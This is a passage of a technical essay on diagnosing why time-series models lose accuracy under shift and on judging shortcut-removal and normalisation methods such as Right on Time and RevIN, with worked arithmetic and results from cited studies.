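Shift alone and a harder test set look the same until the engineer trains a model on the test period. *Tracking Adaptation Time* divides a model's accuracy in a later period by the accuracy of a model trained on that period. A ratio near 1 means that the older model does about as well as the new one, however far its accuracy has fallen. The measure caps the ratio at 1, which hides cases where the older model does better. The uncapped ratio is worth checking because a value well above 1 suggests that the test-period model had too little data. If autumn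 labels are scarce, *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, suggests training the comparison model on a mixture of old and new data.

How engineers choose test examples can also make a test set harder. Recht and colleagues matched their new images to the old ones by how often people agreed with the label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that this measure was noisy, so the matching let in images that were harder than they appeared. Correcting for this bias cut the ImageNet accuracy drop from 11.7 to 3.6 points.

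Overfitting calls for more data or stronger regularisation, distribution shift calls for recordings from the new conditions, and shortcut learning calls for training without the cue. If the test set is simply harder, a better sensor may help more than a better model. *TRACE* (2026), which analyses why an updated model performs differently on the original data, also pairs each part of the performance change with an action.

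### A worked case

The figures in this case are invented. A fault classifier was trained on spring recordings in which most faulty runs were slow. A domain classifier can distinguish autumn windows from spring ones, and changing the speed in held-out windows lowers the fault classifier's accuracy far more than a placebo change does.

| Accuracy | Training | Held-out | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 99% | 97% | 74% |
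| Clean reference | – | 93% | 84% |
| Test-period model | – | – | 90% |

Overfitting accounts for the 2 points between training and held-out windows. The clean reference splits the other 23 points into three parts:

97 − 74 = (97 − 93) + (93 − 84) + (84 − 74) = 4 + 9 + 10

- The cue had added 4 points to the held-out accuracy, which the classifier lost when speed stopped predicting faults.
- Shift costs the reference 9 points, although it ignores speed.
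- Reliance on the cue costs the original classifier 10 points in the test.

The test-period model beats the reference by 6 points, so training on the new conditions could recover 6 of the 9 points the reference lost. The other 3 appear to come from harder data. Removing the cue should raise test accuracy from 74 to 84 per cent, and also training on autumn data should raise it to 90. This kind of model cannot recover the last 7 points, 4 of which come from the cue and 3 from the harder data.

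An engineer who stopped after finding the shift would have blamed it for all 23 points. The test-period model should also go through the cue tests, in case some of its 6-point lead comes from a cue that works only in autumn.

### Checking the arithmetic

The three parts add up to 23 whatever the reference scores, because the intermediate figures cancel. A correct sum therefore doesn't show that the parts measure what they should.

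Removing the cue may also remove real evidence. Suppose balancing the speeds discarded useful examples and so lowered the reference's score by 2 points in both seasons. Without that loss, the reference would have scored 95 and 86 per cent, and the parts would be 2, 9 and 12, so the engineer would have underestimated the harm from the shortcut.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a cue can lower accuracy even when the cue adds no information. In their setup, the answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the cue is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training point has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Training picks the model with the smallest weights that fits this point. Without the cue, that model is 2z₁, which ignores z₂. With the cue, it is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. The model with the cue is always right if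 α = 2, but has twice the error of the model without it if α = −2.

In Brown and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments, models that encoded less information about age were slightly worse at detecting fluid around the lungs. But when the team varied how much information about race its models for detecting enlarged hearts encoded, some were fairer than the original model and just as accurate. How much removing a cue hurts performance therefore has to be measured in each case.

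Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang trained a network to detect whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick and found that removing hair colour as a cue made it more sensitive to earrings. The engineer should therefore test the clean reference for other suspected cues.

The parts also depend on the order of comparison. Going from the reference in spring (93 per cent) to the original classifier in autumn (74 per cent) loses 19 points. If the season changes first, that change removes 9 points and reliance on the cue removes another 10. If reliance on the cue comes first, it adds 4 points and the change of season then removes 23. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, address the same problem when several distributions shift at once. They use Shapley values, which average each contribution over every possible order.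 Here the average losses would be 16 points for the season and 3 for the cue. These averages treat both causes evenly but are less useful for choosing a repair, because removing the cue would gain 10 points in autumn, not 3.

Finally, each part needs a margin of error. Suppose the engineer trains each model with five seeds, and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The 95 per cent margin for the difference between two models' averages is then about 4.4 points. The 10-point and 6-point parts exceed this margin, but the 4-point part does not and could be due to chance. If the original classifier varied as much between seeds as the network that Kraus and colleagues trained on press data with the speed cue, the margin would be about 17 points, larger than any part of the split.

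Varying the random seed doesn't account for chance in the recordings. For correlated test readings, *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) uses a block bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole stretches of the test data at random. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses this method with 20-point blocks and 2,000 resamples. The resulting intervals are too narrow if readings stay correlated for longer than a block.

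That study also compares the two methods on the same blocks. Suppose the original classifier scores 60, 70, 80 and 86 per cent on four equal stretches of autumn data, and the reference scores 71, 80, 89 and 96. Each model's average is uncertain by several points, but the differences between the models are 11, 10, 9 and 10 points, so the average difference of 10 points is much more certain. Pairing works for the 4-, 10- and 6-point differences, which are between two models on the same windows, but not for the 9-point difference, which is between two seasons.

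As with block permutation, four stretches are too few for a significance test. If the test randomly reverses the sign of each difference, its two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/2⁴, or 12.5 per cent.

### When there are no test labels

Without autumn labels, the engineer in the worked case could still measure the 2 points of overfitting and the 4 points from the cue, and show that the classifier relies on speed. The other parts and the size of the drop would be unknown.

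More unlabelled readings may not help. Suppose a force reading is either low or high. In spring, half the readings are high, and 90 per cent of the parts with high readings are faulty, compared with 10 per cent of those with low readings. A detector that flags every high reading as a fault is right 90 per cent of the time. In autumn, 80 per cent of the readings are high.

One explanation is that the tool has worn down and more parts really are under high force. Another is that the sensor has developed a fault that turns 60 per cent of low readings into high ones.

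| | Worn tool | Faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| High readings in autumn | 80% | 80% |
| Faulty parts among high readings | 90% | 60% |
| Faulty parts among low readings | 10% | 10% |
| Detector's accuracy in autumn | 90% | 66% |
| Remedy | Replace the tool and keep the detector | Repair the sensor |

The two situations have the same training data and test inputs, so no method that uses only these data can tell the situations apart. More generally, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that such data determine an arbitrary classifier's test accuracy only if an assumption about the shift also determines P(Y | X) in the test data.

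They also propose a way to estimate test accuracy without test labels. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out windows above it equals the held-out accuracy. The estimated test accuracy is then the share of test windows above the same threshold. On image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But a detector that relies on speed may remain confident when speed is misleading, and the estimate would then be too high.

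A wrong assumption about what caused a shift can be worse than no assumption. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives the example of a model that predicts which users will leave a music service. Recorded activity may fall because people listen less or because a failed link between two tables fills in zeros. The study compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score without current labels: reweighting, which assumes that the users changed, and optimal transport, which assumes that only the recording of their activity did.

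| Average error in the estimated F1 score | Users changed | Recording failed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change in F1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Reweighting | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Optimal transport | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. When both changes occurred, both methods did worse than assuming no change. The study recommends monitoring the data pipeline itself for faults. On the press, the engineer could detect the sensor fault without labelled parts by applying a known force to the sensor.

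The engineer could also settle the question by inspecting and labelling 20 autumn parts with high readings. If at least 16 are faulty, the engineer would blame the tool, and otherwise the sensor. This rule would be wrong no more than about 5 per cent of the time, whether the tool or the sensor is at fault.

Other goals require more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return several possible labels when the right one is uncertain. Suppose the engineer wants 95 per cent confidence that the returned labels include the right one for at least 90 per cent of sound parts and 90 per cent of faulty ones. The paper's method needs at least 42 labelled autumn parts of each kind. With fewer faulty parts, for example, it has to include the label "faulty" in every prediction. If one part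 in ten is faulty, finding 42 faulty parts means inspecting about 420.

Sometimes unlabelled data are enough. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, assume that some way of describing the inputs works in both periods and brings the test data close to the training data. Suppose the engineer knows that this is true of either speed or the force curve, but not which:

- If speed predicts faults poorly in spring, the spring data rule it out.
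- If both work in spring but the autumn speeds are far outside the spring range, the unlabelled autumn data rule out speed.
- If autumn brings familiar speeds and familiar curves in new combinations, only labels can decide between them, though a few are enough.

### When the cue is unknown or there is only one site

An engineer who doesn't know the cue can't train a clean reference. In the worked case, the test-period model would still show that 16 of the 23 points are recoverable and 7 are not. But the engineer couldn't tell that 10 of the 16 come from reliance on speed, or that removing speed would recover those 10 without autumn training data.

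Ibarra and colleagues note that time series often come without information about the recording conditions, which makes a cue hard to identify. Attribution maps and the SAG score can suggest candidates for the cue tests. Even if none of the candidates affects the detector, it may still rely on a cue that nobody has thought of.

Recording at only one site makes it hard to know which patterns will hold elsewhere. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that pooled inputs and answers can't in general reveal which features are stable. In their example, one feature agrees with the answer 75 per cent of the time and another 85 per cent. Two different processes could have produced exactly these data:

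| Agreement with the answer | First environment | Second environment | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process 1, first feature | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Process 1, second feature | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Process 2, first feature | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Process 2, second feature | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The first feature is stable in process 1 and the second in process 2, but both processes produce the same pooled data. Lin and colleagues built image datasets from both processes, with a digit's shape as the first feature and its colour as the second. A method that inferred the environments from the pooled data had a test accuracy of 67 per cent when shape was the stable feature and 18 per cent when colour was. A method that was given the environments scored 66 and 85 per cent, respectively.

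Recording times and similar information can sometimes replace site labels. An engineer with one press can divide the spring data by date, operator or tool change and check whether the link between speed and faults varies between groups. If the link is equally strong in every group, it may be a property of the process or only of this press, and the engineer needs recordings from a second press to find out which.

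## Judging a method meant to remove a shortcut

An engineer who finds that the press detector relies on speed may be unable to retrain it on data without that cue, because nearly all the recorded faulty runs were slow. Some methods keep the same training data but discourage the network from using the cue. To judge such a method, the engineer needs to know how much of the shortcut's harm it undoes, which the train-test gap measures poorly.

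### How Right on Time works

Kraus and colleagues introduced the method Right on Time (RioT) together with the press dataset. A person marks the parts of a window that should not affect the answer, and training then penalises the network for relying on them.

RioT first uses integrated gradients, described above, to give each reading t an attribution e_t. A forecaster has a separate output for each of the W future readings, so RioT calculates one set of attributions per output and averages them. The person supplies a mask a, with a_t = 1 for each reading that should not matter and a_t = 0 for the rest. With D training windows, the penalty is

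L_time = (1/D) Σ_windows Σ_t (a_t · e_t)²

The earlier model, f = 3x₁ + x₂, gives attributions of 6 and 4 for readings of 2 and 4. If the person masks the first reading, the penalty is 6² = 36. With a general weight w on that reading, the penalty is 4w², so training to reduce it pushes w towards zero without changing the weight on the second reading. The penalty applies to any use of the masked reading, so the model loses any real evidence in that reading along with the cue.

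A time mask can't isolate a cue that runs through the whole window, such as the hum of a motor. For these cues, RioT takes the Fourier transform ê of the attributions, and the person masks frequencies k in its real and imaginary parts:

L_freq = (1/D) Σ_windows Σ_k [(a_re,k · Re ê_k)² + (a_im,k · Im ê_k)²]

The full loss is

L = L_task + λ₁ L_time + λ₂ L_freq

where L_task is the ordinary training loss and the two λ values set the strength of each penalty. If λ is too small, the network keeps the shortcut. If it is too large, the network gives up useful evidence to keep its attributions low.

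The transform applies to the attributions, not the window, so it matters that Kraus and colleagues use the absolute value of each reading to compute them. Suppose a network detects a hum by multiplying each reading x_t by sin(ωt) and adding up the results. If the window contains only the hum, ordinary integrated gradients would give attributions of sin²(ωt), which have no component at the frequency ω. With absolute values, the attributions become |sin(ωt)| · sin(ωt), which do have a component at ω, so a mask at that frequency catches them.

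RioT does not need masks on every training series. On Fault Detection A, a public dataset, the FCN's accuracy was 0.74 without RioT, 0.88 with masks on 5 per cent of the training series, and 0.93 with masks on all of them. But the team had planted the cue and generated the masks from its known position. An engineer who has to find the cue first will make mistakes, although performance fell only slightly when up to 10 per cent of the feedback was random.

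### Why the gap is a poor yardstick

For their time-domain tests, Kraus and colleagues replaced a stretch of every training series with a wave that depended on the class. For the frequency tests, they used the faint wave described above. Only the training data contained either cue.

| Balanced accuracy of FCN | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordB, clean reference | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
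| FordB, time cue, with RioT | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| FordA, clean reference | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| FordA, time cue, with RioT | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| FordA, frequency cue, with RioT | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

On FordB, a fall from 0.99 to 0.68 looks like failure. But the test data are noisier than the training data, and even the clean reference reaches only 0.76. The gap splits into three parts:

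0.99 − 0.68 = (0.99 − 0.93) + (0.93 − 0.76) + (0.76 − 0.68) = 0.06 + 0.17 + 0.08

The first part is how far the repaired network beats the reference on its own training data, which still contain the cue. The second is the reference's own loss. Only the last 0.08 is test accuracy that a better repair could be expected to recover.

On FordA, the frequency version closes the gap entirely, but the repaired network's test accuracy is 8 points below the reference. The gap closed partly because the network did worse in training, where its accuracy of 0.83 is 9 points below the reference. The cue was still available in training, so the penalty probably suppressed real evidence as well. Kraus and colleagues suspect the same of the frequency version on FordB. Judging by the gap alone would make the frequency repair on FordA seem far better than the time-domain one, although their test accuracies differ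 by only a point.

### The recovered share

A better yardstick is the share of the lost accuracy that the method wins back. Let b be the test accuracy of the model with the shortcut, m that of the repaired model and c that of the clean reference. The recovered share is

R = (m − b) / (c − b)

It is 0 if the repair changes nothing and 1 if the repaired model matches the reference. The same formula works for error measures such as the mean squared error, because both differences change sign.

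Each accuracy is an average over five training runs, so R has a margin of error. If s_b, s_m and s_c are the standard errors of the three averages, each equal to the standard deviation divided by √5, then approximately

SE(R) = √(s_m² + (1 − R)² s_b² + R² s_c²) / (c − b)

For FordB, the standard errors are 0.013 for b, 0.009 for m and 0.004 for c, which gives a standard error of 0.095 for R. Multiplying by 2.78, a cautious factor for five runs, gives a 95 per cent margin of 0.26.

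| FCN, time-domain cue | With shortcut | With RioT | Clean reference | Recovered share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault Detection A | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.59 to 0.93 |
| FordA | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.86 |
| FordB | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.12 to 0.65 |
| Sleep | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| P2S (press) | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.18 to 0.92 |

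RioT therefore undid a good part of the harm on most of these datasets, but the intervals are too wide to rank the datasets. Sleep has one of the lowest accuracies after repair but the highest share of harm undone, because the cue had lowered accuracy so much there. For FordB, rounding the published accuracies to two decimals could alone move this share between 0.31 and 0.46.

The intervals cover only variation between training runs, not chance in the choice of test series. They are also rough where the harm is uncertain. On the press data, the shortcut model's accuracy varied so much between runs that the 16-point gain is barely larger than its margin of error.

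### A second model on the same data

If FordB's noise limited the repair, another network should also recover little there. OFA, the adapted language model, fell from 0.70 to 0.52 with the time-domain cue and rose to 0.65 with RioT, recovering 0.72 of the drop. The interval for that share, 0.38 to 1.06, overlaps with FCN's, so the two networks may not differ. But FCN's low share can't be taken as a property of the dataset.

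| Recovered share | FCN, time cue | FCN, frequency cue | OFA, time cue | OFA, frequency cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault Detection A | 0.76 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FordA | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| FordB | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Sleep | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

OFA recovered a larger share than FCN in every comparison, and neither network did better with the frequency version than with the time-domain one. The share measures the repair, so an engineer choosing a detector should go by test accuracy instead. On FordB with the time-domain cue, the repaired FCN is more accurate than the repaired OFA (0.68 against 0.65), though it recovered about half as large a share.

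Removing only one of two cues can lower a model's accuracy. When Kraus and colleagues planted both kinds of cue in the Sleep data, FCN's accuracy was 0.10. It rose to 0.24 with only the time mask, fell to 0.04 with only the frequency mask, and reached 0.48 with both. The shares of lost accuracy recovered were 0.27, −0.12 and 0.73, respectively. Kraus and colleagues attribute the weak results from single masks to the network switching to the other cue, much as the lipstick detector began relying on earrings when hair colour was removed.

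### When the repaired model beats its reference

On the Energy dataset, Kraus and colleagues added a regular impulse to the series used to train TiDE, a forecasting model. They describe this impulse, unlike their other cues, as a distraction. The impulse also appears in the values to be forecast, so training error on these data can't be compared with training error on clean data.

| TiDE on Energy, test | With impulse | With RioT | Clean reference | Recovered share |
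|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 1.63 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.87 |

Removing a cue completely should make a model's error equal to the reference's. The repaired model's squared error is 0.05 lower than the reference's, which is more than its margin of about 0.03, so RioT must have done something besides removing the effect of the impulse. However, the repaired model's mean absolute error is no lower than the reference's. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the repaired model probably makes fewer very bad forecasts, while its typical forecast is no better.

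The suggested explanation is that the added frequency works as data augmentation, varying the training data to make the model more robust. The impulse alone can't explain the gain, because the model trained with it but without RioT did worse than the reference. Alternatively, the penalty may be a useful regulariser whichever parts of the input it targets. Kraus and colleagues found that in some forecasting cases RioT still helped noticeably when much of the feedback was random. This is consistent with a general regularising effect, but the correct part of the feedback could also have produced the improvement.

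Applying RioT to the clean training data would help show whether the gain depends on the impulse. If the error there also fell to about 0.21, the gain would have little to do with the impulse, and the repaired model should be compared with a clean model trained with RioT. The initial harm, 0.08, is also slightly smaller than its margin of error, so the formula for the share divides by a number that could be close to zero. For these reasons, a share of 1.63 should not be read as a repair that is 63 per cent better than complete.

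### When the cue did no harm

The forecaster N-BEATS had a test error of 0.47 on ETTm1 when trained on clean data, 0.46 when trained with the impulse and 0.45 when RioT was added. The formula gives

R = (0.46 − 0.45) / (0.46 − 0.47) = −1

A share of −1 would normally mean that the method doubled the harm, but here the error went down, so there was no harm to recover and the share is meaningless.

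The drop of 0.01 could also be due to chance, and the mean absolute error did not change. This case is still a useful safety check because it shows that RioT did not harm a forecaster that was already accurate. It does not show that RioT removed a shortcut, so a paper that averages improvements over many datasets should leave such cases out.

### The advantage of clean validation data

According to its appendix, *Right on Time* tuned the penalty strength λ on validation data that did not contain the cue. The tuning therefore favored whichever value best removed the shortcut.

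An engineer with only spring recordings has no data without the cue. In the worked case above, the original classifier beat the clean reference by 4 points on held-out spring windows, because speed still predicted faults there. Choosing λ on those windows would favour a value near zero and keep the shortcut. The published results show only what RioT can do once someone has collected data without the cue.

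Clean validation data can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut without masks. Kraus and colleagues tested this by training ordinary models on the data with the time-domain cue and ending training when the score on clean validation data stopped improving.

| Test result | With shortcut | Early stopping | RioT | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, Fault Detection A, accuracy | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
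| OFA, Fault Detection A, accuracy | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PatchTST, Energy, squared error | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| TiDE, Energy, squared error | 1.19 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

For FCN, early stopping recovers 0.68 of the loss and RioT recovers 0.76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other three cases, early stopping recovers between 0.31 and 0.41, while RioT recovers at least 0.70. The masks therefore contribute a great deal in most of these cases, but part of RioT's apparent success comes from the validation data.

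The same advantage is common in work on images, where researchers often divide the data into groups by class and cue and report accuracy on the worst group. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), every method in the comparison uses group labels to choose the final model, even those that train without them. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) goes further and uses half of the validation set to calibrate the model. On photographs of birds, a larger and more varied calibration set made the model more robust, so methods that receive different amounts of such data can't be compared fairly.

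### The press reference had different runs

Calculating the recovered share requires testing all three models on the same data. The press experiment did not do this, because Kraus and colleagues split the dataset's 12 runs (one normal and one defective at each of six speeds) differently for the two settings.

| Strokes per minute | Normal, training | Defective, training | Normal, test | Defective, test |
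|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the speed cue | 80, 100, 150 | 175, 200, 225 | 175, 200, 225 | 80, 100, 150 |
| Clean reference | 80, 150, 200 | 80, 150, 200 | 100, 175, 225 | 100, 175, 225 |

The test data is described as unconfounded, but in the test runs for the speed cue, the link between speed and defects is the complete reverse of the link in training. A detector that used speed alone would score close to zero on these runs, not the 0.5 expected from guessing. FCN's 0.66 therefore shows that it had learned a good deal about the force curve. The reference's 0.95 comes from an easier test in which speed and defects are unrelated, so the share of 0.55 reflects both the effect of the repair and the difference between test sets.

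The normal runs at 175 and 225 strokes a minute and the defective run at 100 were in neither training set. Together, these three runs contain 579 series. Scoring all three models on them would give a valid share, but with so few runs, the share would depend heavily on each one.

The masked regions may include evidence of the defect as well as the shortcut. The masks cover four regions of the force curve, about 27 per cent of its length, that an expert marked as varying with speed. In two of these regions, the plate that holds the metal in place touches down and lifts off, and the team produced the defects by changing the hardness of the springs behind that plate. Masking these two along with the two middle regions raised accuracy from 0.78 to 0.82, an increase smaller than the margin of error. We can't tell from the share whether RioT failed to remove the rest of the shortcut or removed useful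 evidence with it.

### Comparing correction methods on images

Delzer and Bender applied five correction methods to the same biased image classifiers, using nine datasets that include photographs of faces and microscope images of tissue. In eight of the datasets, the cue and the class were so closely linked that the rarest combinations made up 1 per cent of the 1,000 images available for training and validation. The table shows the change in average accuracy, with equal weight given to each of the four combinations of class and cue.

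| Method | What it does | Average change, points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Refits the last layer on a small balanced set | +4.2 | −1.2 to +10.2 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high losses | +6.6 | +0.3 to +17.3 |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from the internal features | +10.6 | +0.9 to +27.5 |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | +14.3 | −0.3 to +28.5 |
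| CFKD | Adds edited images that a teacher has labelled | +19.4 | 0.0 to +43.4 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets. RR-ClArC came second overall and is the method most similar to RioT, since both add a penalty to the loss. The results tables contain no clean reference, so we can't tell how much of the possible improvement each method achieved. A gain of 4 points could be nearly all of it on one dataset and a small part on another.

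The ranking also depends on the information each method received. CFKD needs a teacher to judge whether an edited image still belongs to its original class. Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data instead of a human expert, so CFKD benefited indirectly from that data. The other four methods received labels for the cue. When those labels came from clustering attribution maps instead, RR-ClArC's accuracy on images of ovarian follicles fell from 79.8 to 68.8 per cent, below the uncorrected model's 72.5 per cent.

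DFR was also at a disadvantage. Its designers recommend refitting on images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender used training images, usually eight per group. The network already classified most of these correctly because it had memorised them, a known risk with large networks according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. On the follicle images, where DFR had 93 per group, it gained 10.2 points, close to CFKD's 11.4.

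Unlike Kraus and colleagues, Delzer and Bender left the cue in the validation data. Most validation sets had only two images in each of the rarest groups, so a different answer on one image changed the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. After a long search over settings, the version with the best validation score could easily have been chosen by luck. For P-ClArC on the follicle images, the chosen version scored 76.6 per cent in the test, while changing one setting would have given 81.1. The problem was worse for RR-ClArC, which has more settings to tune.

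### How far the image results apply to time series

With any kind of data, a score computed on a handful of examples can vary a lot by chance, so an engineer with two slow, sound runs in the validation set can't tune λ reliably on them. The ranking of the methods is less likely to apply to time series. Delzer and Bender warn that they tested only two-class image tasks with one network design and one cue per dataset, and Ibarra and colleagues found that most time series work on bias concerned unequal performance between groups rather than shortcuts in the model.

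CFKD would probably be the hardest to transfer because it needs a generative model that can make realistic edits and a teacher who can judge them. Most people can tell whether an edited face is smiling, but few could tell whether an edited force curve still belongs to a faulty part. Delzer and Bender met this problem when CFKD failed on one version of the tissue image dataset and they couldn't work out why without a pathologist's knowledge.

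Penalties and projections are easier to transfer. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) studied heart recordings and three image datasets. They added static noise to the first second of one of the 12 channels in the heart recordings, only for patients with an enlarged left heart chamber wall, and applied correction methods from the same families as RR-ClArC and P-ClArC. They warn of "collateral damage" when a network's representations of the cue and valid evidence overlap, because suppressing the cue then weakens the evidence too.

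### Testing a repair against random ones

Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) report the most careful test of a method for removing a shortcut on time series, in *PhysioTRACE*. They trained small classifiers on the outputs of fixed, pretrained networks for brain and heart recordings. The suspected shortcut was information about how the signal had been recorded, such as the device used.

One classifier, the exposed one, learned from data in which the device was linked to the diagnosis. A control classifier learned from the same data, reweighted to remove the link. Both then faced the same test records, weighted first so that the link matched training and then so that it was reversed. If D is a classifier's drop in AUROC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, the excess vulnerability is

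G = D_exposed − D_control

For example, if the exposed classifier falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and the control from 0.72 to 0.71, G is 0.19. The control is the clean reference here.

The repair uses the training data to choose one or two directions, then removes them from the network's output. Mussabayeva and colleagues accept it only if it reduces G more than every one of a set of random removals of the same size and lowers ordinary AUROC by no more than a limit fixed beforehand.

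| Recordings and network | G before | G after | Change in ordinary AUROC | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, planted link, first network | 0.197 | −0.001 | 0.000 | Accepted |
| Brain, planted link, second network | 0.225 | 0.001 | +0.001 | Accepted |
| Heart, ECGFounder | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | Accepted |
| Heart, CLEF-Small | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | Rejected |

The repair of CLEF-Small removed 63 per cent of the excess vulnerability and beat all 100 random removals, but it also lowered ordinary AUROC by 0.039, when the limit was 0.01. AUROC fell because the direction removed also carried evidence about the diagnosis. Judged only by a measure like the recovered share, the repair would have passed as a fair success. On another pair of devices, which had almost no link with the diagnosis, G was 0.00007 and the procedure stopped without attempting a repair. Stopping would also have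 been the right decision for N-BEATS on ETTm1.

The 91 per cent reduction for ECGFounder calls for some caution, since the cue had lowered that classifier's AUROC by only about 2 points. The device was also correlated with who was recorded and when. A classifier given only age, sex and the year of recording had a G of 0.061, higher than ECGFounder's, so the repair did not isolate an effect of the hardware. The procedure covers only classification, and forecasting would need a different test.

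Random removals would be a useful control in the RioT experiments. Training with masks of the same size placed away from the cue would show how much of the gain depends on masking the cue itself.

### What a paper should report

- The test results of the shortcut model, the repaired model and the clean reference on the same test set, run by run.
- The recovered share with its interval, or a statement that the cue did no clear harm.
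- Whether the data used to choose settings contained the cue, and how well early stopping or refitting on the same data works.
- The result of the same method with misplaced masks, and on training data without the cue.
- The cost in accuracy on ordinary data, against a limit set in advance.
- Who or what supplied the masks or cue labels, how many there were and how accurate they were.

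## Judging a method meant to withstand shift

Suppose the press detector fails because its sensors and operating conditions changed, not because it relies on speed. The engineer could rescale each window before it reaches the model, keep adjusting the model during use, or train it on features that look the same in spring and autumn. Researchers often judge such methods by how much they reduce the drop in performance under shift. But as with the frequency repair on FordA, that drop can also shrink because the model got worse on the original data, so the engineer has to check the model's error in the new conditions.

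### How reversible instance normalisation works

Reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, is a popular method for forecasting. For each window x of past readings, it calculates the window's own mean μ_x and standard deviation σ_x and gives the network f a rescaled window:

x̃ = α · (x − μ_x)/σ_x + β

The network forecasts on this scale, and RevIN then reverses the rescaling:

ŷ = σ_x · (f(x̃) − β)/α + μ_x

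Training determines α and β, which are the same for every window. With α = 1 and β = 0, this is the instance normalisation used by the traffic forecasters discussed earlier.

RevIN rescales each window, which removes differences in level or scale both between periods, as when a household starts to use twice as much electricity, and between series, as when one household uses twice as much as another. It doesn't remove a change in shape, such as a new daily rhythm. It also can't remove conditional shift, because similar windows are still similar after rescaling.

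### Testing each part of RevIN

In March 2026, Berthelier and colleagues reported tests of RevIN's parts. They trained PatchTST, a transformer, to forecast 24 steps from the previous 168, and compared RevIN with standard normalisation, which rescales all windows using a single mean and standard deviation from the training data. The table gives mean squared errors on later dates, averaged over five training runs.

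| Test data | Standard normalisation | RevIN without α and β | RevIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, new customers | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Electricity, same customers | 20.56 | 8.52 | 8.52 |
| Solar, new sites | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Traffic, new sensors | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.30 |

On Electricity, RevIN cut the error 25-fold for new customers but only 2.4-fold for customers in the training data. Most of the larger improvement therefore comes from correcting for differences in scale between customers rather than for the change of period. On Traffic, RevIN raised the error by 12 per cent.

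RevIN's learnable values α and β made almost no difference. Across all datasets and window lengths, RevIN reduced the error relative to no normalisation by an average of 70.63 per cent with them and 70.62 per cent without them, probably because the network's first and last layers can already apply a fixed scale and offset.

The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. For DLinear, a simple linear forecaster given 504 past readings, the error on new electricity customers was 12.44 with standard normalisation, 1.70 with none and 1.43 with RevIN. The error with standard normalisation was almost nine times the error with RevIN, but RevIN improved on the unnormalised model by only 16 per cent.

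Changing how the training loss was calculated also had a large effect. When Berthelier and colleagues calculated it on rescaled values, PatchTST's error on new electricity customers fell from 0.93 to 0.59. They suggest that rescaling gives small and large customers equal weight. If a paper introduces a new normalisation and a new loss together, its results don't show which of them produced the gain.

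They attribute the harm on Traffic to normalisation moving the training and test inputs further apart, since the distance between them rose from 0.32 to 0.92. But that distance depends on the units of the data. Standard normalisation, which only changes the units, raised it to 1.39. Another possible explanation is that the level of traffic helps to predict what comes next, and RevIN removes it from the network's input.

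### When the level is evidence

For example, suppose the water level in a tank rises by 2 at each step until the tank is full at 100. Readings of 40, 42 and 44 are followed by 46, but readings of 96, 98 and 100 are followed by another 100. The two windows are identical once rescaled, so the network must give them the same output. Reversing the rescaling makes the two forecasts differ by 56, but the right answers differ by 54, so no amount of training can make both forecasts right. Berthelier and colleagues illustrate the problem with a similar signal that reaches a ceiling.

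If a force above 100 indicates a fault on the press, a detector that receives only rescaled windows can't apply that rule. An engineer can check whether the level matters by giving the network each window's original mean and standard deviation as extra inputs. If this lowers the error on the held-out set from the same period, normalisation was removing useful information.

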